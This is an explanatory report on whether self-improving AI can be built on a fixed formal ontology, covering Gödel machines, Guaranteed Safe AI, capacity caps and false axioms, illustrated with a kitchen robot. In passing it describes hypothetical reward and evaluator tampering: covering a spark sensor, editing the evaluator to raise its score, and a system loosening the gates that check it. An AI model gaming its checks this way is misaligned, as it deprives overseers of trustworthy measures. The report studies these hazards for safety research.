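# Can Self-Improving AI Be Safely Built on a Fixed Formal Ontology?

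## What is a formal ontology, and what does it mean to fix one in a self-improving system?

A formal ontology describes, in the language of logic, what kinds of things exist in a domain and how they relate. Computer scientists borrowed the word "ontology" from philosophy, where it means the study of what exists, and use it for a set of terms and rules from which a program can draw conclusions. A hospital's ontology might contain the kinds Disease, Organ and Drug, the relation "treats", and a rule that only a Drug treats a Disease.

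Designers of an AI system that can rewrite its own code want its goal to keep the same meaning as the code changes, and they want a proof that each change is safe. Both seem to require a language that stays the same from one version to the next. Some designs therefore fix the formal ontology and let the system change everything else. Whether this can work depends on what exactly is fixed and what happens if the fixed part is wrong.

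### A kitchen robot

Take a robot that heats meals. Its ontology has four kinds of thing, Metal, Ceramic, Paper and Food, and one property, Sparks, short for "sparks in a microwave". These words are its *vocabulary*. It also has two *axioms*, statements that the robot takes as true without proof: everything belongs to exactly one of the four kinds, and only Metal sparks. In logical notation the axiom about sparks is

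$$\forall x\,(\mathrm{Sparks}(x) \rightarrow \mathrm{Metal}(x)),$$

or, for every thing x, if x sparks then x is Metal. From the two axioms together the robot can prove that nothing Ceramic sparks, and so that a Ceramic mug is safe to heat.

So far nothing connects these symbols to an actual mug. Replacing "Metal" with a nonsense word throughout would leave every proof valid. *Bridging rules* make the connection by linking the ontology's terms to sensor data or to things in the world. One rule might apply the label Metal to whatever looks bright and mirror-like in the camera image, and another might determine Sparks from a light sensor inside the oven.

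Designers can fix any of these parts and leave others open. If they fix only the vocabulary, then after an accident the robot could give up the axiom that only Metal sparks, but it could never add a word for a material its designers had not thought of. If they fix the axioms but not the bridging rules, then when a non-metal object sparks, the robot can restore consistency by relabelling the object as Metal. This keeps the axiom's wording but changes which things it is about. If they fix only the bridging rules, the robot keeps applying the label Metal to the same camera reading, whatever it comes to believe about Metal. A *fixed ontology* is one in which the system may not change the vocabulary, the axioms or the bridging rules, and two designers who both claim to have one may have fixed different parts.

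### Four kinds of error

A mug with a gold rim shows the effect of a *missing category*. The rim is metal and can spark, the body is ceramic, and the robot must assign the whole mug to one kind. If it chooses Ceramic, it can prove that the mug is safe. If it chooses Metal, it will reason about the mug as it would about a saucepan. Dropping the axiom that everything belongs to exactly one kind would not be enough, because the robot would still be unable to express that the rim, not the whole mug, sparks.

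A *false axiom* is a different problem, because the ontology already has the words to state the truth. A grape cut almost in half gives off sparks and glowing plasma in a microwave, although it contains almost no metal. The robot's vocabulary can express "some Food sparks", but its axioms rule that sentence out.

An ontology can have *too coarse a grain* even if all its axioms are true. In a microwave, a smooth spoon often heats without a spark, while crumpled foil may spark within seconds. The ontology classes both as Metal, and its axiom that only Metal sparks is true of both. But a robot that has to avoid sparks will always refuse to heat the spoon, and one that estimates how often Metal sparks will get an average that is wrong for both objects. This error is hard to notice because no observation contradicts any axiom.

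The last is a *wrong bridging rule*. The robot's software labels a sheet of foil as Paper because the camera shows its dull side. The robot then uses true axioms about foil and paper to construct a valid proof that the sheet will not spark.

The repair could be a new word, a withdrawn axiom, a finer division of Metal, or a retrained camera, and the evidence may not show which is needed. If something labeled Paper sparks, it could be that some paper sparks, that the thing was foil, or that it was paper with a metal thread in it, a kind the robot's ontology lacks. If the robot is allowed to change only its bridging rules, it will change those, whatever the true cause. An error in a part that the system is not allowed to change is a *frozen error*, which no evidence the system gathers can correct.

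### Self-improvement

The idea that a machine might improve itself without limit goes back at least to the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) considered a machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow.

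*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that he gave no algorithm for this. It classes Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program as a learning system rather than a self-improving one, because the program changed its play in response to results but its learning algorithm stayed as Samuel had written it. Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1987 work came closer to self-improvement, with mechanisms by which a system generates and tests modified versions of itself. His Gödel machine of 2003 is a design for a program that rewrites its own code only when it can prove that the rewrite will raise its expected reward.

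*Self-improvement* means that a system changes its own code, model or learning procedure, or builds a new system, in order to perform better. This report calls both the changed system and the new one a *successor*. For Ren and colleagues, the change must also last and must come from the system's own activity. A chatbot that adapts to a user during one conversation and loses the adaptation afterwards does not qualify. Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, also distinguish lasting change from recursive change. A coding agent that stores a repair as a reusable skill has made a lasting change. Improvement becomes recursive when it changes the procedures that generate, judge or admit later changes.

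Michael Sellitto of the AI company Anthropic said its model, Claude, led about zero per cent of the company's model-building at the start of 2026 and 26 per cent by August (Rediff, *Why Anthropic Wants A 'Speed Limit' On AI's Self-Improvement*, 2026). The evaluation organisation METR found that Anthropic's benchmark scores were rising about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, mostly because of AI, though people were still in control (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). At the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that models cannot yet build their successors without people but may soon be able to (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*).

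"Changing itself" can mean several things, and the differences matter for a fixed ontology. The robot's *policy* is the rule that determines what it does based on what it senses. It changes its policy when it starts heating soup for two minutes instead of three. Its *representation* is the set of terms in which it describes the world, which changes when it adds a kind for gilded ceramic. Its *learning procedure* determines how experience alters it, for instance how many sparks it must see before it revises an estimate. The *evaluator* is the test, checker or judge that decides whether a self-change is accepted. Suppose the evaluator counts sparks per hundred meals. If the robot could edit the evaluator to count only sparks from things with the label Metal, it would improve its score at once, even though grapes would still burn.

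To fix an ontology is to hold all or part of a system's representation of the world constant while some or all of the rest of the system may change. This is easy to do in a hand-written system, but it is less clear what it would mean in a present-day one. Ren and colleagues describe a modern agent as the numerical parameters of a large neural network plus a scaffold of prompts, memory, tools and control logic. Designers could put a list of kinds and axioms in the scaffold and lock it. But the network has its own way of representing the world, spread over the same parameters that produce its behaviour, so retraining it to behave better may also change how it represents the world, even if the list stays locked.

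### Goals, beliefs and an ideal agent

A *utility function* is a rule that gives each possible outcome a number measuring how good it is by the system's goal. Suppose a hot meal without a spark has utility 1, a spark has utility −10, and a meal warmed slowly on the stove has utility 0.6. If the chance of a spark is 5 per cent, the microwave has an expected utility of 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−10) = 0.45, which is less than 0.6, so the robot should use the stove. These utilities apply to outcomes as the robot's ontology describes them. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, notes that programmers who assign utilities by hand must be able to understand the ontology, and that they may not understand one that an agent has learned from experience.

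In the Bayesian account of belief, a probability such as the 5 per cent comes from a *prior*, which gives each hypothesis a probability before the evidence comes in, and from the evidence itself. The agent multiplies each prior probability by the probability that the hypothesis gave to what the agent observed, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose the robot holds a wrapper and thinks it nine times as likely to be paper as foil. It runs a test whose result is three times as probable if the wrapper is foil as if it is paper. The odds on foil go from 1:9 to 3:9, and its probability rises from 10 to 25 per cent. A second, independent test with the same result raises it to 50 per cent.

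Bayesian updating multiplies a hypothesis's prior probability by a factor that depends on the evidence, so a hypothesis that starts at zero stays at zero. For this reason Good, a Bayesian, gave the existence of God a small positive probability, so that evidence could in principle change his mind, according to Gizmodo. An axiom works like a prior of one. If a robot holds as an axiom that only Metal sparks, it gives probability zero to every hypothesis on which grapes spark, and that probability stays at zero no matter how many grapes the robot burns.

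The set of all descriptions of the world that a learner is able to consider is its *hypothesis class*. For the robot, the vocabulary and the axioms mark its limits. Updating moves probability about inside the class and never outside it. When no member of the class is true, statisticians speak of *misspecification*, and the question becomes how badly the available hypotheses stand in for the truth. The usual measure is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*. For a true distribution P and a stand-in Q it is

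$$D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)},$$

which is zero when P and Q agree and positive otherwise. It is the average amount, on a logarithmic scale, by which an observation favours P over Q. If halved grapes really spark in half of all trials, an estimate of 60 per cent has a divergence of about 0.03 bits, and an estimate of 90 per cent about 0.74. An estimate of zero, which the robot's axioms impose, has an infinite one, since a single spark is something that Q declared impossible.

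One response is to make the hypothesis class as wide as possible. AIXI, an idealised agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter described in 2000, considers every environment that a computer program could simulate. It gives a program of length ℓ bits a prior weight of 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>, so a ten-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as a twenty-bit one. AIXI discards the programs that do not reproduce its observations so far, then uses the remaining ones to find the action with the highest expected reward. The reward is a number it receives with its other input. No computer could carry out this procedure in full, but AIXI is useful as a limiting case of an agent with almost no restriction on what it can believe about the world.

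But AIXI's goal concerns its own input, not mugs or ovens, and the possible sequences of input are the same whatever theory of the world the agent adopts. De Blanc grants that this sidesteps the problem of a changing ontology, but finds it unsatisfactory because a reward signal is only a proxy for the changes in the world that the designers want, and the agent may try to manipulate the signal. If the robot's reward came from the light sensor in the oven, it could get the same reward by covering the sensor as by keeping sparks out.

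Goals and proofs about the world both need terms for things in the world. Suppose the robot's designers have proved that no successor will ever put Metal in the microwave. The theorem protects the kitchen only as long as "Metal" keeps its axioms and still refers to the right things. But a better theory of sparks may not include Metal as a category. It would use electric fields, conductivity and sharp edges to account for the gilded mug, the grape, the spoon and the foil alike. A poor set of concepts can also limit what a system is able to conceive of, even if its predictions are good. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, imagines an alien intelligence with little intuition for Newtonian mechanics, which might predict the result of every mechanical experiment and still be unable to conceive of the wheel.

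So the designers face a dilemma. If the robot adopts the better theory, its goal of keeping Metal out of the microwave may no longer be well defined, which de Blanc calls an ontological crisis. The old proof also won't apply until someone translates it into the new terms. If the robot keeps the old terms, its goal stays well defined and the proof still holds, but it will keep certifying gold-rimmed mugs as safe.

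## Why keep the ontology fixed?

A robot that keeps certifying gold-rimmed mugs may still be better than one whose goal and safety proofs stop applying whenever it learns something. The four arguments for keeping the ontology fixed concern the system's goal, the proofs about its successors, the people who oversee it and its ability to learn. A designer can accept one without the others.

### A goal that stays defined

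Before a robot replaces itself, it has to use its present goal to compare the successor with its current version. Suppose the current version warms everything slowly on the stove, for a utility of 0.6, and a proposed successor uses the microwave, with a 2 per cent chance of a spark. With the utilities from the earlier example, the successor's expected utility is 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × (−10) = 0.78, so the robot should accept it. The calculation works because both versions predict outcomes in the same terms. If the successor predicted only electric field strengths, the utility function would not assign a value to any of its predictions.

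If the vocabulary is fixed, the utility function has a value for every outcome the vocabulary can describe. No self-change adds or removes an outcome, so a goal that makes sense for the first version still makes sense for the thousandth. A fixed vocabulary also keeps safety rules meaningful. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) requires a system's model of the world to be detailed enough to express the rules its designers care about. If a self-change removed "spark" from the model, a rule against sparks would no longer mean anything.

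In a forum post from around the start of 2026, one author proposed doing this directly in a neural network. The design places "fixed ontological invariants" in a layer beneath the learned representations and prevents training from changing that layer. As the author points out, engineers already freeze parts of networks, so the locking is feasible. But the post reports no working system or experiment, and leaves even a toy version for later. It also gives no reason to expect the layers above to keep using the locked terms in the same way, since a network could retain a frozen code for Metal and learn to make its decisions without it.

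The main objection to the argument is that a goal can stay defined and still be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss Goodhart's law, which says that a measure that tracks harm well in ordinary situations may stop tracking it once a system optimises the measure. For example, a weak robot that avoids sparks will mostly avoid fires, but a much more capable successor might find a way to heat food that scorches the cupboards without producing sparks. Self-improvement can therefore make a definition less reliable even though its wording stays the same.

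Defenders can reply that people can at least predict and correct a system with an outdated goal, whereas a system whose goal has become undefined has no basis for choosing. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest ways to limit the damage. They want safety rules that a system can satisfy completely, so that it gains nothing by pushing further. They also consider writing the top-level rules in logic and using neural networks to learn which physical states count as instances of a human concept. This second idea gives up part of the fixed ontology, since it keeps the vocabulary constant but learns the bridging rules from data.

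### Proofs need fixed premises

A self-improving system may go through more versions than anyone can check one by one. Mathematical induction offers a shortcut. Let *P* be a safety property and S<sub>0</sub>, S<sub>1</sub>, S<sub>2</sub> and so on the successive versions. Then

$$P(S_0)\ \wedge\ \forall n\,\big(P(S_n)\rightarrow P(S_{n+1})\big)\ \Rightarrow\ \forall n\,P(S_n).$$

If the first version is safe, and every safe version accepts only safe successors, then all versions are safe. But the safety property *P* has to mean the same thing throughout, and the premises used to prove that safe versions accept only safe successors have to keep holding. If version 7 redefines Metal, a proof about what version 6 would accept no longer covers version 8. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which changes itself only after proving that the change is justified, also depends on fixed premises.

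The best-known current programme for proofs of this kind is Guaranteed Safe AI, the name that Dalrymple and colleagues give to a family of approaches with three components. The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect the world. The *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. The *verifier* checks whether the system meets the specification according to the world model, and produces a proof or a bound on the probability of failure. Household robots are among their own examples. For the kitchen robot, the world model would describe what happens to each kind of object in the microwave, and the specification might allow one fire in a million years of use. The verifier would then try to establish that

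$$\Pr\nolimits_{M}(\text{the policy violates the specification})\le p,$$

where *M* is the world model and *p* the permitted risk. The subscript matters a great deal. This is the probability of a fire in the model, and it equals the probability of a fire in the kitchen only if the model is right.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest several ways to deal with the possibility that a world model is inaccurate. One is to use a set of world models, or a probability distribution over them, and require safety in all of them or under a suitable weighting. For something as complicated as human behaviour, the model can include a range of things a person might do, and the verifier must show that the policy is safe whichever they choose. Another approach is conservative over-approximation, in which the model includes more possible effects than will really occur.

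Over-approximation can compensate for a poor ontology. The robot's designers could drop the axiom that only Metal sparks and allow that any object might. The robot could then no longer prove that the gold-rimmed mug is safe, even though its ontology has no term for a gilded rim. However, it may also refuse to microwave anything. Over-approximation also covers only outcomes that the ontology can describe. If a plastic lid gives off toxic fumes and the ontology has no term for fumes, then no set of models written in that ontology, however large, includes the danger.

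Designers can also weaken the guarantee to allow for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that is safe in the model for *n* steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)<sup>n</sup>. Over a thousand steps, this lower bound is 99.9 per cent if ε is one in a million, but only 37 per cent if ε is one in a thousand. The calculation requires a value for ε, however, and a team that has never thought of gilded mugs cannot estimate how often they will turn up.

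The proposal's remaining protection is a monitor that compares observations with the model's predictions during use and hands control to a simpler backup system when they don't match. Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that every safety strategy rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes them explicit. That seems right. They add that if an AI system can reliably carry out dangerous plans, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This is less convincing, because such a model might exist only inside the AI system, in a form that neither people nor a verifier could use.

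Critics have concentrated on the gap between model and world. Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, object that when every model available to a system is false, a policy can pass the verifier and still be catastrophic. They also object that checking one policy against one model leaves out what the system later learns from the results of its own actions. Yet their remedy is to fix more, by restricting what the system can believe, for instance with a risk module that cannot output a probability of failure below some floor.

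The kitchen robot shows how this helps. If *p* is the chance of a spark, the microwave has an expected utility of 1 − 11*p*, which falls below the stove's 0.6 once *p* exceeds about 3.6 per cent. A floor of 4 per cent on *p* would therefore keep the robot at the stove whatever evidence it gathered. The designers have chosen this frozen error on purpose, and it is safe as long as they know which appliance is the greater fire hazard. If it is the stove, the same floor makes the kitchen more dangerous.

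In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) describes how engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a formal tool to rule out internal faults in the Perseverance rover's landing software before it landed on Mars in 2021, but proved nothing about the landing itself. He cites an analysis that attributes roughly a fifth of the failure risk of Mars missions to software, so even a perfect proof about the code would not reduce the other four-fifths. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds raises a similar problem in biology, where he thinks the models such proofs would need are wildly beyond the state of the art. He supports using AI to write verified software, but not as a substitute for work on AI safety.

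A commenter on the essay replied that Dickson had attacked a more ambitious proposal than the one Dalrymple and colleagues made. Dickson had assumed that proving DNA harmless would mean simulating whole human bodies for years, and the commenter pointed to a narrower goal in their paper, a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. That goal is much more plausible. But Dalrymple and colleagues also propose an AI system that would check, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful use stays under a cautious limit, and Dickson's doubts about modelling still apply to that system. Even the narrower guarantee may not cover a newly designed pathogen, because a list of pathogens is itself a small fixed ontology.

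Fixed rules of proof have a drawback even when the model is correct. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) proves that any checkable set of rules that never approves an unsafe program must fail to approve some safe ones. A system that accepts only certified successors will therefore reject some good ones.

The largest test of the approach is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of ARIA, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. It began under David Dalrymple in 2024 with two aims: to show that frontier AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verifying "gatekeeper". Both aims have since changed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that he had cancelled the part of the programme that would have developed specialised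 AI, because he expected general frontier models to acquire many of the needed abilities anyway. Ammann's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), moves the £18 million set aside for that part into tools for modelling and proof. Ammann also concedes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

Nora Ammann has succeeded Dalrymple as director, and the programme runs until the end of 2027. Its applications now centre on cybersecurity, where eight new projects share £22 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. ARIA dropped a planned second round of projects on systems that combine software with physical processes. Cybersecurity is a favourable place to start because a computer program is already a formal object, so a model of it can be much more accurate than a model of a kitchen. Ammann also cites a precedent from an American defence programme, in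 which formally verified components such as the seL4 microkernel, the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attack by expert testers, including on a manned helicopter.

The change in the programme's theory matters most for a fixed ontology. Ammann argues that committing to a single modelling language would limit the tools too early. The programme is instead looking for a "meta-ontology", a common framework in which people and AI agents can express and combine many modelling languages. Ammann compares it to the relational model behind modern databases, which defines what a table is but lets users decide which tables they need. In such a framework, the general language and the proof checker stay constant, while the list of kinds can change from one application to the next. Each proof still needs only its own premises to stay fixed. When they change, someone has to prove the result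 again, but AI is greatly reducing the work this takes.

### An ontology that people can read

A hand-written ontology is also easier to inspect, which is an advantage even if nobody uses it to prove anything. Anyone who has seen a grape spark in a microwave can read "Only Metal sparks" and quickly see that it is false. The same false belief is far harder to find when it is spread over the parameters of a neural network. De Blanc's point that programmers must understand the terms to which they assign utilities applies to everyone else who has a stake in the system.

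Dalrymple and colleagues think hand-built world models give the best understanding of what a model assumes and where it applies. They compare this with other safety-critical industries, where developers must state the assumptions behind a safety case and a regulator can challenge them. Companies or governments that distrust each other could inspect the same specification and check the same proof. *AI and World Models* (2026) makes a stronger demand, for an explicit and stable model of the physical, social and mental worlds, including the common ground between system and user. It says designers must build this model with symbolic AI or conventional software so that they can prove things about it. A stable ontology also saves work, because each change requires a new audit.

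An ontology small enough to read may be too small to be accurate. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that people may be unable to write adequate models for systems that deal with human users, the economy or delicate ecosystems, and that a model of human behaviour may have to give up either accuracy or readability. Past attempts to build large ontologies by hand give some idea of how serious this problem is.

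An auditor who reads the axioms also learns nothing about the bridging rules. Dickson asks how an inspector with a proof about a DNA synthesiser could know that the machine on the bench, with all its wiring and chips, is the one the proof describes. An auditor of the kitchen robot could approve every axiom about foil and paper and never discover that the camera misidentifies dull foil as paper. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, traces how errors in observation, memory or prediction can lead to unsafe decisions and persist through later updates. An audit would have to cover every step from camera to action.

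The usual reply is to have AI systems write the world model as a readable program, which people then examine. Dalrymple and colleagues note that nobody then has to read the proofs, because a checker of a few hundred lines can confirm them. People still have to judge what no checker can settle. Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions as proving becomes automatic, and wants tools that show auditors edge cases, counterexamples and hidden premises. It is not yet known whether such tools can keep up with a fast self-improving system.

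But the argument from auditing gives no reason to keep an ontology fixed forever. Lawyers can follow a legal code through its amendments, and auditors could follow an ontology that changed rarely and in readable steps. Ammann wants workflows that let teams revise models and specifications as they learn. The argument therefore supports requiring the system to get approval before it changes its own ontology, while leaving people free to change it.

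### A limit on what the system can represent

Even if a system had no proofs to preserve and no auditors to satisfy, there might be a reason to limit how it rewrites its ontology, because a learner that can represent more patterns can also fit more coincidences. Learning theorists measure this flexibility as *capacity*. One standard measure is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the size of the largest set of examples that the rules in a hypothesis class can label in every possible way.

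Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, use the example of a learner that sorts numbers between −1 and 1 into two groups. For the robot, the number *x* could be an object's shininess and the groups "sparks" and "does not spark". The learner decides by the sign of a polynomial of degree *d*:

$$h(x)=\mathrm{sign}\,(w_0+w_1x+w_2x^2+\dots+w_dx^d).$$

With *d* = 0 the polynomial is a constant, so every object gets the same label. The learner can give a single object either label but cannot give two objects different labels, so its capacity is 1. With *d* = 1 the learner has one cut-off point. It can label two objects in all four ways, but it cannot label three objects "sparks", "does not spark", "sparks" in order of shininess, so its capacity is 2. In general, a polynomial of degree *d* can change sign at most *d* times, so the learner's capacity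 is *d* + 1.

The learner can modify itself in two ways. It can switch to a different procedure for adjusting the weights *w*, which changes how it searches among the polynomials it already has. Or it can raise the degree by one, which gives it new polynomials. Raising the degree never worsens the best fit to the existing data, because the old polynomials are still available, and often improves it. A learner that judges itself by that fit can therefore approve one increase after another. By degree 19 it can match any labels on 20 objects of different shininess, even labels chosen by coin toss, so a perfect score is no evidence that it will label a twenty-first object correctly.

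The theorem of Wang and colleagues makes this general. A class is *distribution-free learnable* if, for any margin of error and any acceptable chance of failure, some number of examples is enough for the learner to come within that margin of the best rule in the class, whatever process generates the examples. Let G<sub>reach</sub> be the set of all rules in all the classes that the system's self-changes could lead it to. Then learnability survives self-modification if and only if there is a finite number *K* such that

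$$\mathrm{VC}(G_{\text{reach}})\le K.$$

If there is such a bound, the observed error is close to the true error for every rule in the set at once, given enough examples. With *m* examples, the gap shrinks roughly as √(*K*/*m*). Without a bound, however many examples the system has, the set contains rules to match every labelling of some larger sample, so no amount of data is enough for every source. Bounding each class separately does not help, because a class with only one rule has a capacity of zero, but a system that can move freely among such classes can reach every rule.

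To stay on the safe side, Wang and colleagues propose a Two-Gate rule. The system accepts a change from class H<sub>old</sub> to class H<sub>new</sub> only if

$$\hat R_V(h_{\text{new}})\le \hat R_V(h_{\text{old}})-(2\varepsilon_V+\tau)\quad\text{and}\quad H_{\text{new}}\subseteq G_{K(m)},\ \ \mathrm{VC}(G_{K(m)})\le K(m).$$

The first gate is a validation margin. R̂<sub>V</sub> is the error rate on a separate set of validation examples, ε<sub>V</sub> is the largest likely difference between that rate and the true one, and τ is the smallest real improvement worth having. The second gate is a capacity cap. The new class must lie inside a set of rules that the designers chose beforehand and whose capacity suits the *m* training examples.

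Suppose ε<sub>V</sub> is two percentage points and τ is one. A change is then accepted only if the error on the validation examples falls by at least five points, say from 20 to 15 per cent. In that case the old rule's true error was at least 18 per cent and the new rule's is at most 17, so the true error fell by at least one point. Since this holds for every accepted change, a system that starts at 40 per cent can accept at most ten changes if the best rule under the cap errs 30 per cent of the time.

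Today's neural networks generalise well despite their enormous capacity, which is an obvious objection to keeping the ontology fixed. Wang and colleagues accept that a large network may do well on favourable data, but reply that a learner which keeps enlarging its own class has no guarantee that holds for all data. How much this matters depends on how much one wants a worst-case guarantee. The guarantee also requires the examples to be independent draws from an unchanging source, which is not what a robot gets if its own actions affect what it sees next. The gates themselves need protection too, because a system that could edit them would have reason to loosen them.

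The guarantee is also a relative one. It compares the system's final rule with the best rule in the final class. If R<sub>final</sub> and R<sub>best</sub> are the true error rates of these two rules, then with high probability

$$R_{\text{final}}-R_{\text{best}}\ \le\ c\,\sqrt{\frac{K+\ln(1/\delta)}{m}},$$

where *K* is the capacity cap, δ is the allowed chance that the training examples are misleading, and *c* is a constant, if one ignores slowly growing logarithmic factors. The right-hand side shrinks as data accumulate, so the system's error approaches R<sub>best</sub>. But R<sub>best</sub> itself does not shrink. Suppose the robot is sorting cutlery and foil, all of which it can describe only as Metal, and three in ten of these objects spark. The rule "Metal does not spark" errs 30 per cent of the time and the opposite rule errs 70 per cent of the time. The robot will learn the better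 rule and go on being wrong about three objects in ten, with every guarantee intact.

A cap on capacity also doesn't favour any particular ontology. One ontology might sort objects into four materials, and another into four shapes, such as smooth, edged, pointed and crumpled. In either, a rule about sparks specifies which of the four kinds spark, so there are 16 possible rules and the capacity is 4. The capacity stays at 4 even if the designers let the robot switch between the two ontologies. Matching every labelling of five objects takes 32 different rules, and the two together have only 30, because "everything sparks" and "nothing sparks" belong to both. If sparks depend on shape, the robot could switch from materials to shapes and make far fewer mistakes without exceeding the cap.

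## What happens when a machine that changes itself only on proof has a false axiom?

Capping a learner's capacity limits how many rules it can reach, but not what it assumes. The clearest case for studying such assumptions is the Gödel machine, which rewrites itself only when it can prove from its axioms that the rewrite will be beneficial. Schmidhuber (2003) set out the design in *Gödel Machines* and revised it up to 2006. He states every premise and step, so one can trace exactly what a false premise does.

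### From axioms to a rewrite

The machine is an ordinary computer that runs in discrete steps until it stops at step *T*. Its whole memory at step *t* is a string of bits, *s*(*t*). One part holds inputs from the world, another holds outputs such as motor commands, and another holds the software, *p*. At the start, the software has two components that share the computer's time. The *problem solver* interacts with the world and can be any existing learning program, even a mediocre one. The *proof searcher* looks for improvements to the software, including improvements to itself. In the kitchen robot, the problem solver would heat meals while the proof searcher worked out whether a faster way of planning arm movements was worth installing.

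The designers supply a utility function. Schmidhuber's standard example is the expected sum of all rewards from the present step onwards:

$$u(s,Env)=E_{\mu}\Big[\sum_{\tau=time}^{T} r(\tau)\ \Big|\ s,Env\Big].$$

Here *Env* is the state of the environment and *r*(τ) is the reward that the machine receives as an input at step τ. *E*<sub>μ</sub> is an average over possible futures, weighted by the probability distribution μ that governs how the environment reacts. The machine may know only that μ belongs to some set *M* of possible distributions.

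To prove anything about *u*, the searcher needs premises. They come in six groups.

| Axioms | Subject | Example for the kitchen robot |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | How each instruction changes the memory | The step counter goes up by one at each step |
| Reward | What inputs are worth, and what computing and acting cost | A hot meal earns 1; a motor command costs 0 |
| Environment | How the world may respond to outputs | Food in the oven never sets off the light sensor |
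| Uncertainty | Arithmetic, probability and the handling of strings | The probabilities of all outcomes add up to one |
| Initial state | The contents of the memory at step 1, software included | Bits 7 to 9 held 010 |
| Utility | The overall goal | The formula for *u* |

The searcher runs small programs, called proof techniques, that write proofs, because going through all proofs in order of length would take far too long. It gives each technique time in proportion to a probability that is higher for shorter programs. In the tenth round, a technique with probability 1/4 gets 256 steps and one with probability 1/1,024 gets a single step, and these allowances double each round. A technique can extend a proof only by adding an axiom, a recorded observation or the result of a rule of inference, so it cannot add an invalid step. Schmidhuber concludes that it cannot prove an incorrect theorem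 either, but this is right only if the axioms are correct.

A proposed rewrite is a program called *switchprog*. Before the machine may run it, the searcher has to prove a *target theorem* of this form:

$$u\big[s(t_1)\oplus(switchbit(t_1)=1),\,Env(t_1)\big]\;>\;u\big[s(t_1)\oplus(switchbit(t_1)=0),\,Env(t_1)\big].$$

The switchbit is a single bit of memory, and ⊕ means "the same state, except that the bit has the given value". The left side is the utility if the bit is 1 at a future step *t*<sub>1</sub>, in which case the machine hands control to *switchprog*. The right side is the utility if the bit is 0 and the current software keeps running, including its search for other rewrites.

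An instruction called *check* tests whether the last line of the current proof is a target theorem. If it is, and *t*<sub>1</sub> is still far enough in the future, *check* sets the bit to 1, waits until *t*<sub>1</sub> has passed and starts *switchprog*. The new program may overwrite everything, including the proof searcher and the text of the axioms, except for a few hardware areas such as the clock and the input.

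### What the optimality theorem requires

Schmidhuber's Global Optimality Theorem shows that a machine can take the first provable improvement without being short-sighted. For any utility function that can be written formally, and assuming that the axioms are consistent, every rewrite that follows the proof of a target theorem is worth more than waiting for the searcher to produce a different one. The robot would therefore adopt a planner that saves one second per meal only after proving that switching was worth more than continuing to search, even though another hour might turn up a planner that saves ten.

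The right-hand side of the inequality is the value of leaving the switchbit at 0 and continuing to search, so it already includes every better rewrite the searcher might find later. If waiting an hour were worth more than rewriting now, the inequality would be false. The left-hand side likewise includes all the further self-changes that the new software would make. A proof of the inequality therefore shows that the present rewrite is worth making when everything it leads to is counted, so the machine needs no separate supervisor for its later changes.

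The theorem takes the utility function and the axioms as given, and it assumes that the axioms are consistent, meaning that nobody can derive both a statement and its negation from them. Consistent axioms can still be false. For example, "every mug in the kitchen is blue" is consistent even if one of the mugs is red. A consistent system can therefore prove that a rewrite is the best choice when it is not, as long as the system does not also prove the opposite. Schmidhuber argues that a consistent system could not prove this, and his argument holds if the axioms are true of the actual hardware, rewards and environment. If they are not, the theorem is about utility in the world that the axioms describe.

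Later papers differ on this condition. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) defines a family of self-modifying programs and proves that, with suitable components, they make exactly the same rewrites as Gödel machines. It also carries over the optimality theorem, repeating the step from consistency to a true comparison of utilities. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, require more than consistency. They count a proof-checking gate as reliable when its proof system is *sound*, meaning that it proves only true statements.

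### A false axiom that nothing contradicts

Schmidhuber's definitions are precise enough to construct a case with a false axiom, though he does not work through one. Suppose the robot's axioms assign a penalty of 0 to each motor command. In fact, each command wears down the arm, damage that the designers would rate at 2 on the reward scale. The robot has no sensor for wear. Its proof searcher finds a rewrite that issues one extra motor command per step, earning 1 more unit of reward each time. Under the axioms, the net gain per step is 1 − 0 = 1, but the actual result is 1 − 2 = −1. Over 1,000 steps, the rewrite causes a net loss of 1,000 units, although the robot had proved it would gain 1,000.

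The proof is valid. The axioms are consistent, and every input the robot receives matches its predictions. The conditions of the optimality theorem all hold, and the robot has made the best change available according to its axioms. If the rewrite keeps the searcher, the searcher will continue to use the same axioms, which imply that undoing the change would lose 1 per step.

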